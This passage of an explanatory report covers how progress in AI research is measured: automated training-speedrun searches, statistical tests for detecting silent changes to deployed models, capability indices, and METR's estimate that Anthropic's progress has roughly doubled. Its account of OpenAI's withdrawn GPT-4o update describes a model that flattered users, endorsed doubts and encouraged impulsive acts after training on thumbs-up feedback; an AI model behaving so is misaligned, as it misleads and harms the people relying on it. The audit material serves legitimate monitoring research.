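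Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with a genuine gain of about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 gained about 1%. At METR's price, $10,000 of human work would have bought a gain of about 4%. The contest's maintainer would have accepted changes worth only 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and 50% of GPT-5.5's. He rejected the other changes mainly because they were brittle. One, for example, froze part of the model just before it reached the target. He praised GPT-5.5's faster method of loading data, which the agent found by studying timings in its logs.

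The horizons depend heavily on how much a 1% gain is assumed to cost people. If it costs $1,000 instead of $2,500, the horizon for Opus 4.8 falls from $3,300 to $120, and if it costs $10,000, the horizon rises to $14,400. The size of the agents' gains doesn't depend on that assumption. Experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs, and METR thinks a better-designed setup would have lowered the cost of the gains without making them much larger.

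### Hundreds of trials or thousands

Experiment counts have also been reported for other automated searches, and at first sight they seem to show steeply falling returns. *'The Karpathy Loop'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Karpathy's agent found about 20 improvements to nanochat on a small model, and that the same changes cut the training time of a larger one by 11%. Tobias Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, tried Karpathy's method on one of his company's models and reported a 19% gain overnight.

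| Search | Experiments | Reported gain | Starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lütke | 37 | 19% better performance | A company's internal model |
| Karpathy | About 700 | 11% less training time | Code that one expert had tuned |
| Prime Intellect | About 10,000 | 2% fewer training steps | The record in a public contest |

These results don't form one curve, because the searches measured different things and started from recipes that people had already improved to different degrees. Karpathy's agent could change almost anything in 630 lines of code. Prime Intellect's agents had much less freedom, and many of their runs only repeated earlier ones with new seeds.

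The 2% counts only how far Prime Intellect's agents improved on the human record of 2,990 steps. The agents originally aimed to beat 3,500 steps and finished at 2,930, a cut of 16%. Their gain per run is about a ninth of Karpathy's if measured from 3,500 steps, and about an eightieth if measured from 2,990. Neither comparison is fair, because people kept setting new records during the two weeks and the agents copied their methods.

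Prime Intellect tested how much the agents depended on that help. In one round it required every idea to be new, and neither agent improved on the baseline. They were much better at combining and tuning known methods, though they seldom checked whether earlier additions were still useful. When one agent finally removed the harmful parts of its recipe, the record improved by about 20 steps, a third of the agent's eventual lead over the human record. Such removals made up only about 5% of all runs, so some of the apparent fall in returns came from a poor choice of experiments.

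### Whether cheaper trials make up for smaller gains

Progress per month is the number of trials run that month multiplied by the share that succeed and the average gain from each success. Karpathy's agent needed about 35 trials for each 0.6% gain. If both the success rate and the gain halved, the agent would need four times as many trials to keep the same pace. Whether a developer can afford the extra trials depends on how quickly automation makes them cheaper and whether the agents get better at choosing which ones to run.

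Agents have quickly improved at research work. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* reports that in 2025 the best agents struggled to reproduce known speedrun records, even with detailed hints. By mid-2026, agents were setting new records. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's figures, in which the share of research and development work that AI completes with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. It also cites evidence that AI systems can sometimes predict better than human experts which ideas will work, which would reduce the number of trials needed for each success. But OpenAI's GPT-6 still failed some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days.

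Writing more code doesn't speed up research by the same factor. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per person per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa of METR estimates how much this speeds up research, in an analysis that some of his colleagues dispute. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, eight times the code makes each of them about 2.8 times as productive (8^0.5). Research also needs computing power, and if labour has a weight of 0.55, the overall pace is only about 1.8 times as fast (2.83^0.55). The figure would be lower if AI writes wordier code or if staff now build tools they hardly need.

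These extra trials also count as effort. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 in July 2026, it said that the share of its research computing that went to running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. A forecaster who counted only staff would miss this work and conclude that returns to research were rising. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* leaves this growth out of its estimate of *r* because OpenAI did not disclose the starting share.

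If AI eventually does all the research, each improvement in efficiency also increases the effort available for the next one. In the simplest version of the model, effort (*E*) grows in proportion to efficiency (*A*), so the growth rate of *A* is proportional to *A*^(λ−β). Progress speeds up if *r* is above 1 and slows down if below. Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's estimates for three fields of AI and get a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. With those values, each doubling of efficiency would take 76% as long as the one before, and progress would be ten times faster after about a year and a half.

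That calculation leaves out any shortage of computing, and dividing *r* by three, as Ho and Whitfill suggest, would turn the acceleration into a slowdown. It also depends on the difference between λ and β, which the data determine less precisely than the ratio. A λ of 0.70 and a β of 0.505 would give the same *r* but only half the acceleration. A λ of 1.40 is also suspiciously high, because it means doubling the number of researchers would more than double the pace of progress. In a July 2026 report published by Epoch AI, Phil Trammell argues the opposite for very large AI workforces, whose progress may depend on how well they can divide up the work and recombine the results.

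*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* estimates that the feedback is currently too weak to sustain itself. One extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index takes roughly 17% more effective compute. If *r* is 1, a model that is one point better must make research at least 15% more productive to sustain the feedback. The paper's rough estimate for the period since coding agents appeared is 9%, and rising, so growth in staff and computing must supply the rest.

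Better data could narrow these estimates considerably. Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly assigned computing budgets and comparing how many improvements they find. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests a cheaper version that uses AI agents in place of people. It also recommends that companies publish how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI models, since outsiders have almost no figures for the last.

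## Detecting unannounced changes in deployed models

Karpathy and the speedrun contestants recorded each change as they made it. Users of a commercial model have no such record, so they must work out from its answers whether anything behind the product name has changed.

### What can change behind a name

A developer can change a deployed model by retraining its weights. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports five major updates to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, in about a year, all under the same name. A developer can also rewrite the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that a model reads before each conversation. In 2025, altered system prompts reached users of xAI's chatbot Grok three times. xAI blamed rogue employees for two incidents and a bad update for the third.

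A developer can also redirect an existing model name to a different model. In October 2026 Google began sending requests for gemini-3.7-flash to the newer gemini-3.8-flash, as Facchini notes in *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026). Companies that rent out models can save money through *quantisation*, which stores the weights with fewer bits and slightly alters the answers. The developer can also change the tools a model may use, the harness around it, or how long it reasons before it answers.

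A new search tool may improve a product, quantisation mainly cuts its running cost, and a faulty routing rule makes it worse. To an outsider, all three appear as a shift in the answers.

### A procedure for outsiders

A tester writes a fixed set of prompts and, on each test date, sends every prompt several times at different hours. The tester saves each answer with the date, the exact model name, the settings and any version label the server returns. The tester also sends the same prompts to a control, such as an open-weight model (one with published weights) running on the tester's own machine with its software kept unchanged. If the control's scores shift too, something in the test has changed, perhaps the program that marks the answers.

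The tester also needs to know how much an unchanged model varies. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) recommends a null test, which compares two separate samples from the same model and should find no difference. The next step is to make changes of known size to an open model and see which ones the test detects. A tester who then finds no change in a commercial model can state how large a change the test could have missed.

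Settings matter as much as prompts. Kaplan trained a small reasoning model on medical advice and varied how much of it was subtly harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, as it did by default, its behaviour looked normal until 90% of the advice was harmful. With reasoning switched off, its behaviour worsened steadily as the harmful share grew, so a tester who used only the default setting would have missed most of the change.

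A single overall score can hide a change. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found that one component of a model's bias halved between June and August while a related component stayed the same, although the model's name had not changed.

### Testing whether two sets of answers differ

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats detecting a change as a comparison of two distributions. A model gives varied answers to the same prompt, each with some probability. The test checks whether the old and new answers could have come from the same distribution.

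Their best version compares answers token by token. The *match* between two answers to the same prompt is the number of positions at which they have the same token. The distance between the old and new samples is then

*D* = average match(old, old) + average match(new, new) − 2 × average match(old, new)

If the model hasn't changed, old answers resemble new ones as closely as they resemble each other, and *D* is close to zero. To see how large *D* can get by chance, the tester pools all the answers, shuffles them into two random groups and recalculates *D*, then repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. If the real *D* is larger than 99% of the shuffled ones, chance is an unlikely explanation.

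With about 10 answers to each of 20 to 25 prompts, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% for quantised or watermarked models, at a false-alarm rate of 5%. Gao and colleagues then checked 31 endpoints that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, where an endpoint is one model as served by one provider. Eleven endpoints gave answers detectably different from those of Meta's published weights. Each check cost less than a dollar.

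This test can't show improvement, because *D* stays the same if the old and new samples swap places. Its size is also a poor guide to quality. On a set of coding problems, *D* accounted for only 39% of the variation in the accuracy gaps between versions, partly because two bad versions can fail in very different ways.

Telling whether a model has got better or worse requires questions with known answers. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) is the best-known early comparison of this kind. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% in its March 2023 version to 51% in the June version, partly because the June version was less likely to reason step by step when asked. GPT-3.5 got much better at the same task. The two versions had different labels, so the change did not happen under a fixed version name, but OpenAI had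 not explained what it had altered.

### Cheaper monitoring

Repeating a benchmark every day is expensive. One public project, DailyBench, tested five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. Two newer methods need only the first token of each answer.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, use the probabilities that some providers return with each token. They send the letter "x", record the log probabilities of the most likely next tokens, and use the same kind of shuffling test to compare the averages over time. Almost any change to the weights shifts these probabilities slightly. However, only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for models, returned them.

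The second method uses only the model's text output. Temperature sets how much randomness a model uses, and at zero the model should always choose its most likely token. For a few prompts, two tokens are almost exactly tied, and a tiny change in the weights can decide which one the model chooses. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) find such prompts by sending many short ones three times each and keeping those that get more than one answer. They found at least one such prompt on 78% of 131 endpoints.

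Both teams tested their methods on open models that they had altered by small, known amounts. In the table, a detection score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a score of 1 means the method perfectly separated altered models from unaltered ones. The teams used different sets of altered models, so their scores are not directly comparable.

| | Token probabilities | Tied tokens |
|---|---|---|
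| Detection score on altered models | 0.915 | 0.90 |
| Yearly cost of hourly checks at GPT-4.1 prices | $0.14 | $2.20 |
| Commercial endpoints monitored | 189 | 53 |
| Length of monitoring | Over 4 months | 23 days |
| Suspected lasting changes | 37 | 8 |

The first study found 37 changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. The second study found a rate of about 2.4, but it covered different endpoints for a much shorter time and used a different threshold. In the first study, 34 of the 37 changes affected open-weight models, which users might expect to stay the same, and none affected OpenAI's 19 endpoints.

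Nobody knows how many of these changes were improvements. New chips or server software can also trigger a detection when the model itself hasn't changed. One of the eight changes in the second study matched a public notice from Together AI, which had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters. When the first team asked four providers about earlier detections, two did not reply and two declined to give details, though Nebius, one of the two that replied, said it makes changes regularly.

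### The same model a year later

Facchini's study tested a version of GPT-4.1 with a date in its name, which developers use to signal that a version will stay fixed. Facchini gave the model a pitch for a start-up and asked it to decide how much to invest. The pitch was the same each time except for the founder's name and university. Facchini made 5,400 requests in September 2025 and repeated them with the same prompts in September 2026.

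In the first run, founders from elite universities received 0.47 standard deviations more money than the others. The gap was 0.37 a year later and 0.38 in another run five weeks after that. A premium for founders with French names fell from 0.30 to zero. Taken together, the nine effects Facchini measured changed by more than chance would explain (*p* = 0.005), though no single change passed the strictest test.

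This is moderate evidence that the model's behaviour changed while its name stayed the same. The 2025 run did not save the server's version label, and outputs alone cannot show whether OpenAI changed the model or only how it served it. The lack of alarms on OpenAI's endpoints in 2025 is consistent with the result, because the change could have come later or been too small to trigger an alarm.

The same study shows why one session of testing is not enough. GPT-5.6 Sol's preference for elite universities halved in five weeks, from 0.34 to 0.17. Facchini attributes the drop to instability rather than a silent update, because the figure had already moved from 0.27 to 0.42 between the two halves of the first run. A tester who collects all the baseline answers in one afternoon will underestimate this noise and report changes that never happened.

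### Changes that escape detection

Benchmarks are poor at detecting quantisation. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) reduced a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to 8-bit precision, and its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, fell from 78.17% to 77.84%. Confirming a difference that small would take about 250,000 independent questions per version, but MMLU has only 14,042. Programs trained to recognise a model by its writing did no better than guessing at telling the quantised version from the original.

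Changes are even harder to detect when a provider mixes answers from the original and changed models. When Cai's team replaced a fifth of a large model's answers with answers from a quantised copy, Gao and colleagues' test flagged a change about 5% of the time, no more often than for an unchanged model. On smaller models, the test detected fewer than 20% of quantised copies even without mixing. The median of 77.4% is therefore too high for some of the changes that cost-cutting providers are most likely to make.

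The choice of prompt affects how easily a change can be detected. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) tested a small model with its weights cut from 16 bits to 4. On one prompt with many plausible answers, 42% of the replies identified the 4-bit copy, so about 72 requests would be enough to detect a provider that used it for a tenth of its traffic. On a more predictable prompt, the detection rate was 6%, barely above the false-alarm rate.

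A dishonest provider could also recognise test prompts and send them to the genuine model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes a method that is harder to spot, because the tester sends each prompt only once. The tester ranks the reply among many replies from a trusted copy of the model. If the provider is serving the same model, the ranks spread evenly from lowest to highest. The method works only for open-weight models, since the tester needs the trusted copy.

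### How many questions a small gain needs

Suppose a model answers 70% of benchmark questions correctly, and a silent update raises this to 72%. If the tester gives each version a fresh set of questions, the number needed per version is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two accuracies, and the constants are the same as in the earlier formula for training runs. The answer is about 8,100 questions. Ten such gains would take the model from 70% to 90%, and detecting that difference takes about 60 questions per version.

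With a more typical benchmark of 500 questions, a tester who compares each version only with the one before has a 10–17% chance of detecting any one step. The tester would probably report "no significant change" eight or nine times out of ten while the model's error rate fell by two thirds. The difference between the first and last versions is about eight standard errors.

That comparison is possible only if someone kept the old results, because providers withdraw old versions. Of the four models Facchini tested in September 2025, only GPT-4.1 was still available under the same name and by the same route a year later. Unlike a developer, which can keep an old training recipe and rerun it, an outsider has to save the model's answers.

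Saving the answer to each question, not just the total score, also makes small changes easier to detect. If both versions answer the same questions, the ones that both get right or both get wrong add no noise to the comparison. If an update corrects 6% of the answers and spoils 4%, for the same net gain of 2 points, about 2,000 questions are enough to detect it instead of 8,100.

Detecting a slowdown is much harder than detecting the total gain. Suppose the first five updates raise the score from 70% to 80%, and the next five add only 5 points. The tester has to compare two differences, each with its own sampling error, and needs about 3,100 questions for each of the three versions. Even a clear result would need careful interpretation, because each further point removes a larger share of the remaining wrong answers.

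### OpenAI's withdrawn update

According to OpenAI's account of its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the company's engineers often test many minor adjustments separately, combine them into one model and then evaluate the result. This update included changes to the use of feedback, memory and recent data, each of which had looked beneficial by itself.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

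OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. One of them rewarded the model for answers that users had given a thumbs-up, and users sometimes prefer agreement. Earlier experiments on training recipes showed that the combined gain from several changes can be smaller than the product of their separate gains. In this case, the combined result was bad enough that OpenAI withdrew it.

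The new version did well on OpenAI's benchmarks, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but no test in the release process measured flattery. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be "fairly subtle", but it has since promised to announce subtle updates too.

### Anthropic's two post-mortems

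Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs. On 5 August 2025, the first began sending about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for very long texts. A routine change to how the company distributed traffic made this much worse on 29 August, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, the bug affected 16% of requests. Two other bugs in late August corrupted the choice of tokens, so some users who wrote in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the reply.

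Users complained from early August, but at first Anthropic could not tell their complaints from the usual variation in feedback. Its own evaluations did not detect the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The faults also overlapped and affected different platforms at different rates. The average rate was low, but some users were severely affected because the system tended to keep sending their follow-up messages to the same wrong server. An outside tester with a few accounts could easily have seen either no fault or a very bad one.

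The second case, from spring 2026, involved the software around the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints to three changes. In March the company lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium to shorten long waits, and told users so in the product. Later that month, a change meant to save money on idle sessions introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning. In April, the company added an instruction to the system prompt to keep messages short.

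Only the first of these was a deliberate trade of quality for speed. Anthropic had tested the new prompt line for several weeks and found no harm. It then removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of evaluations, one of which showed that the new line had caused a 3% drop. If the score fell 3 percentage points from about 70%, detecting the drop would take about 3,800 questions per version, with a separate set for each.

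None of the three changes affected Claude's API, which other companies' programs use to access the model directly. A monitor that sent "x" to the API every hour would have found nothing, even while Claude Code's users were getting worse results. Detecting such changes therefore requires testing the product people use.

### What post-training and software can add

If one line of a prompt can lower a model's performance by 3%, good changes to the same software should be able to raise it by as much. Davidson and others surveyed such improvements in 2023, including tools, better prompting and software that lets a model work in several steps. They estimated that most were equivalent to increasing training compute more than fivefold, and some more than twentyfold. Any fine-tuning usually cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

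On Amodei's illustrative curve, a fivefold gain adds 14 points to the share of coding tasks solved, so a developer could improve a product considerably without training a new base model. But the survey included no new experiments, and it estimated each technique's value on tasks that suited it. A web browser, for example, helps a model look up facts but does little to help it with algebra. The figures also describe models from 2023 and earlier, and a technique stops adding separate value once developers train the same skill into the model.

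Some of these gains come from using more computing for each answer. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly less intelligent results than high effort, with much less waiting. Raising the default again made Claude Code better but also increased the computing used per task. An outsider who sees only the improved answers would probably credit a better method.

Separating the two requires recording the time and tokens used for each task as well as the score. A tester can measure the harness's contribution by changing only the harness and keeping the model and its effort setting fixed. Claude Code's releases have version numbers, so an outsider who kept the old releases could in principle run the same model in each and compare the results.

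## Estimating progress inside companies that outsiders cannot see

Outsiders can't learn what a company keeps to itself by testing its deployed products, so they have to infer it from overall progress. They measure how fast the company's models improve, subtract the part due to extra computing, and look for unannounced improvements in the remainder.

### One scale for many benchmarks

A single benchmark measures progress for only a few years, because early models score close to zero on it and later ones close to 100%. A capability index gets round this by borrowing a method from exam statistics called item response theory. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) sets out the formula for a mathematics index built to be comparable with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The chance that a model answers a question correctly is

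*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

Here θ is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A computer searches for the values that best reproduce all the known scores at once. Two models that never took the same test can then be compared through other models that share tests with both.

Suppose a test has a difficulty of 140 and *a* is 0.1. A model with an ability of 140 gets 50% of the answers right, one at 150 gets 73%, and one at 160 gets 88%. The second ten-point rise in ability adds less to the score than the first, but both count equally in the index.

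The ECI's units are arbitrary. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores exactly 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) exactly 150, so one point is a twentieth of the gap between them. The scores are also imprecise. In a data set Epoch AI compiled up to December 2025, GPT-5.2 scores 152, with an interval from 149 to 157.

ECI scores are far too imprecise to show a small improvement. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* estimates that one ECI point takes roughly 17% more effective compute, so a compute-equivalent gain of 2% adds about 0.13 points. A company could make 20 such gains, which together add 2.5 points, and its new score would still fall within the old score's uncertainty interval.

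Anthropic keeps its own version of the ECI, the AECI, which includes scores for models it has not released. A point on the AECI may not equal a point on the ECI, so comparing growth rates between the two is safer than comparing scores.

### Compute growth and the remainder

If each point takes 17% more effective compute, a rise of *g* points a year means that effective compute grew by a factor of 1.17^*g*. Dividing this by the growth in training compute leaves the growth in efficiency:

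yearly efficiency gain = 1.17^*g* / yearly growth in training compute

According to Epoch AI, the best ECI score rose by 15.5 points a year after April 2024, which corresponds to 11.4-fold annual growth in effective compute. If the training compute of leading models grew fourfold a year, the remaining growth is about 2.9-fold, as much as 53 successive 2% improvements would produce.

For the two years before, the same calculation implies that training methods got worse, which contradicts every experiment on the subject. The best score rose by 8.3 points a year, equivalent to a 3.7-fold increase in effective compute, and dividing by the assumed fourfold growth in compute leaves 0.9. Either compute grew more slowly in those years or a point did not always represent a 17% increase in effective compute. The second possibility also matters a lot for the later period. If a point represents 12%,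 the remainder falls from 2.9-fold to about 1.4-fold, and if it represents 22%, the remainder rises to 5.5-fold.

Even a correctly calculated remainder would include more than small steps. It would include large ideas, above all training models to reason at length before answering. It would also include extra computing at the time of use, since the ECI lists GPT-5.2 at its "xhigh" effort setting and Claude Opus 4.5 with a thinking budget of 32,000 tokens. Developers can also train models on the kinds of task found in benchmarks, which raises the index more than it raises general usefulness.

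Errors in the compute figures also end up in the remainder. Epoch AI lists training compute of about 5 × 10^26 FLOP for xAI's Grok 4 and 6.6 × 10^25 for GPT-5, yet GPT-5 scores 2.6 points higher. These figures imply that OpenAI's methods were about 11 times as efficient as xAI's. But the range given for GPT-5's compute is 2 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, so the apparent advantage could be anywhere from about 4-fold to 37-fold, even before accounting for error in Grok 4's figure.

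### Proprietary technique against scale

With hundreds of models instead of two, some of these errors should average out. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, collected 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with their training compute and their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test. They used regression to divide the scores into four parts:

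ln(*y*/(1 − *y*)) = constant + 0.79 · log₁₀(*C*) + period + developer + model

The left side is the log-odds of a correct answer, where *y* is the score adjusted for guessing. Multiplying compute *C* by ten raises the log-odds by 0.79. The period term covers progress that all developers share, the developer term covers a company's lasting advantage over small developers (the "secret sauce"), and the model term covers the rest. A term of size *d* has the same effect as multiplying compute by 10^(*d*/0.79). For the latest period *d* was 0.69, so shared progress had the same effect as multiplying compute by 7.5.

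Proprietary technique did matter. Microsoft's models were about 60 times as efficient as those of small developers, and DeepSeek's were 2.3 times as efficient. Efficiency also varied among models from a single company, with a 41-fold difference between the 90th and 10th percentiles. At the frontier, however, Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of performance to compute. The table gives their breakdown, in log-odds, of the rise in the best score from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 and of the reduction in size of the smallest model from a major developer that scores at least 15%.

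| Component | Best model | Smallest model scoring 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer's own technique | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Model-specific factors | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total | +2.5 | +0.1 |

The second column is the better evidence for unseen techniques. It shows a 50-fold fall in compute, to which private and shared methods contributed about equally. Some of that efficiency may have come from larger models, though. Mertens and colleagues count the use of a teacher model as part of the "secret sauce", and their compute figure for the student model excludes the compute used to train the teacher.

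The first column probably overstates the role of scale. It starts from Llama 2 70B, although GPT-4 was already available and scores 12 points higher on the ECI. Training compute grew 5,000-fold from Llama 2 70B to the later model, but about 190-fold from GPT-4, using Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4's training compute. Starting from GPT-4 would cut the contribution of compute from 2.9 to 1.8, which would still be the largest item.

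The compute figure for GPT-4.5 is an outsider's estimate. If it is ten times too high, compute's contribution falls by 0.8, and most of the puzzling −1.3 attributed to model-specific factors disappears. Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without such estimates and still found that compute was the dominant factor, though excluding them also removed the leading proprietary models.

The study provides very little information about the companies whose secrets matter most. OpenAI's developer term corresponds to a factor of about 10, but the 95% range runs from roughly 0.2 to 550, and Anthropic's range is almost as wide. The developer term is also fixed over time, so if a company kept adding small improvements, most of them would be counted under "model-specific factors", together with noise and measurement error. Those factors account for 47% of the variation in scores.

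The data also cannot show whether shared progress was slowing. The estimated gain was already 7.8-fold in the middle period, October 2023 to June 2024, and was 7.5-fold in the last, which would suggest a sudden stop. Among the major developers alone, however, the gain rose from 1.5-fold to 2.2-fold, and neither of these two figures is distinguishable from no progress. The study leaves out reasoning models, the main new development of late 2024.

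### Release dates and impressions

Most people judge the pace of AI by comparing a new model with the last one they used. Suppose two companies both improve their models by 15.5 index points a year. If one releases a model every year and the other every two months, each release improves by 15.5 points at the first company and about 2.6 at the second. On the invented test described earlier, one release would raise scores from 50% to 82% at the first company but only from 50% to 56% at the second, and many of the second company's users would conclude that progress had stalled.

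*The unseen acceleration*, a December 2025 newsletter from Transformer, describes a year in which AI advances had become more incremental but added up to a great deal. They were most noticeable in coding agents, which most people never use.

Epoch AI warns that more frequent releases can cause the opposite error, making progress look faster than it is, depending on how the analyst counts the data points. One of its remedies is to draw a line between successive best models and read off a value for every day, which gives each month the same weight however many releases it contains.

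Secrecy adds another lag. Suppose a company's scores rise 15.5 points a year. If it always holds its models back for six months, public scores are about 8 points too low but grow at the right rate. If the delay lengthens from two months to five over a year, the public sees only nine months of progress in that year, and growth appears to be 11.6 points. A slowdown in public scores may therefore mean only that a company has become more cautious or secretive.

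### Epoch AI's tests for acceleration

The near-doubling of ECI growth in April 2024 comes from fitting a line with one bend to the data. Epoch AI took 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025 and kept the 17 that set a new best score. It tried 5,000 dates for the bend and chose 8 April 2024, which gave the smallest errors.

A bent line always fits at least as well as a straight one, so Epoch AI compared them using two standard scores, AIC and BIC, that penalise extra parameters. The bent line scored better on both. When Epoch AI resampled the data at random 2,000 times, the bent line scored better on AIC in 90% of cases and on BIC in about 80%. The 90% interval was 1.3 to 3.1 for the speed-up and March 2023 to August 2024 for its date. Growth very probably did speed up, but the date is uncertain to within about a year and a half. Epoch AI did not compare the bent line with a smooth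 exponential curve, so it could not say whether the change was abrupt.

Epoch AI's April 2026 study addressed that gap with a harder test. It compared eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. The study fitted each curve to the data up to a cutoff, used it to predict what came afterwards, then added one observation and repeated the process. Epoch AI had decided in advance to judge the curves mainly on their errors over the six months after each cutoff. Curves that fit every small fluctuation in past data tend to do badly on such a test.

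Three of the four measures tested showed acceleration: the ECI, the mathematics index, and METR's time horizon for software tasks. Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, fit all three best. Reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves fit each measure nearly as well, so the test favours a speed-up but doesn't settle its shape. The shape chosen greatly affects long forecasts.

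The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code for an unusual machine-learning problem, without external tools. Epoch AI had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so its analysis could easily have missed a change. But the other three measures cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and developers can train models directly to get it right, so the faster growth may not extend to work that is harder to check.

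### One model and the date of the break

All of these tests pool models from different companies. A test on a single company uses fewer models, so its result can depend on one of them. Anthropic fitted a line rising 13.6 AECI points a year to eight models, ending with Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Mythos Preview, released in the spring of 2026, scored 5.8 points above that line.

Everyone can agree on those 5.8 points and still disagree about the speed-up. Suppose that progress followed the old line until *t* years before Mythos Preview and then ran straight up to it. The new slope divided by the old one is

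1 + 5.8 / (13.6 · *t*)

Placing the break half a year before the release gives a speed-up of 1.85, and placing it seven weeks before gives about 4.2. The estimated speed-up at Anthropic did vary from 1.86 to 4.28 depending on the breakpoint, so a single estimate mostly reflects the analyst's choice of date.

The next model, Claude Opus 4.7, was about one point above the old trend line, within the normal error, but it was weaker than Mythos Preview and so provided little evidence about the company's best model. Mythos Preview reportedly belonged to a new and larger tier of models, so extra training compute could have produced a single jump, after which growth would return to its old pace. Telling a single jump from a lasting change in slope would require later models and reliable compute figures, and Anthropic had not published either.

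### METR's study of Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) a week later. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of efficiency in pretraining and reinforcement learning, training compute by area, headcount, and spending on AI agents. They also held about 15 interviews. Anthropic withheld information in a few cases and kept the most sensitive topics out of the interviews. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) says the work took about two and a half full-time staff, and that METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models but no payment.

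METR estimates that AECI scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic would make about as much progress in one year as it used to make in two. The interval doesn't include uncertainty about how to do the analysis. According to Bot Mutiny, other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests this figure may be lower because Anthropic's early scores understate how good its models were, or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

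Its overall judgement is looser than the index estimate. Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times. Some of the team disagreed, and they are less sure that the speed-up extends to broader, vaguer work.

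An earlier estimate of about 1.7 came from one of Anthropic's system cards (the technical reports that accompany its models). The blogger thezvi explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that adding recent internal models raised the estimate to 1.9. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. The later models pulled further away from the old trend line. They would have run parallel to it if Mythos had been a single jump, with growth at the old rate before and after, as someone looking only at public models could argue.

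However, the models provide less evidence than three independent observations would. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's graph in several ways and noticed that Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 share dates with public models. Their scores are also within 1.7 points of those models' scores, which is about three weeks of progress at the new rate of 29 points a year. dprkay suspects that they are versions of the same underlying models. A jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate fit the points quite well. That is still a substantial acceleration, but noticeably less than 1.9 times.

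### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the simplest alternative explanation, did not cause the speed-up. Mertens and colleagues could still be right about the importance of compute, because compute that keeps growing at the same rate can supply most of each year's progress without explaining any of the change in pace.

With compute ruled out, METR attributes most of the present acceleration to Anthropic's heavy use of AI in its own research. Bot Mutiny gives METR's guess as about 80% of the acceleration, not of total progress. If the pace has doubled from 1 to 2 and AI supplied 80% of the increase, the company would be moving at about 1.2 without AI, so AI would account for about 40% of current progress.

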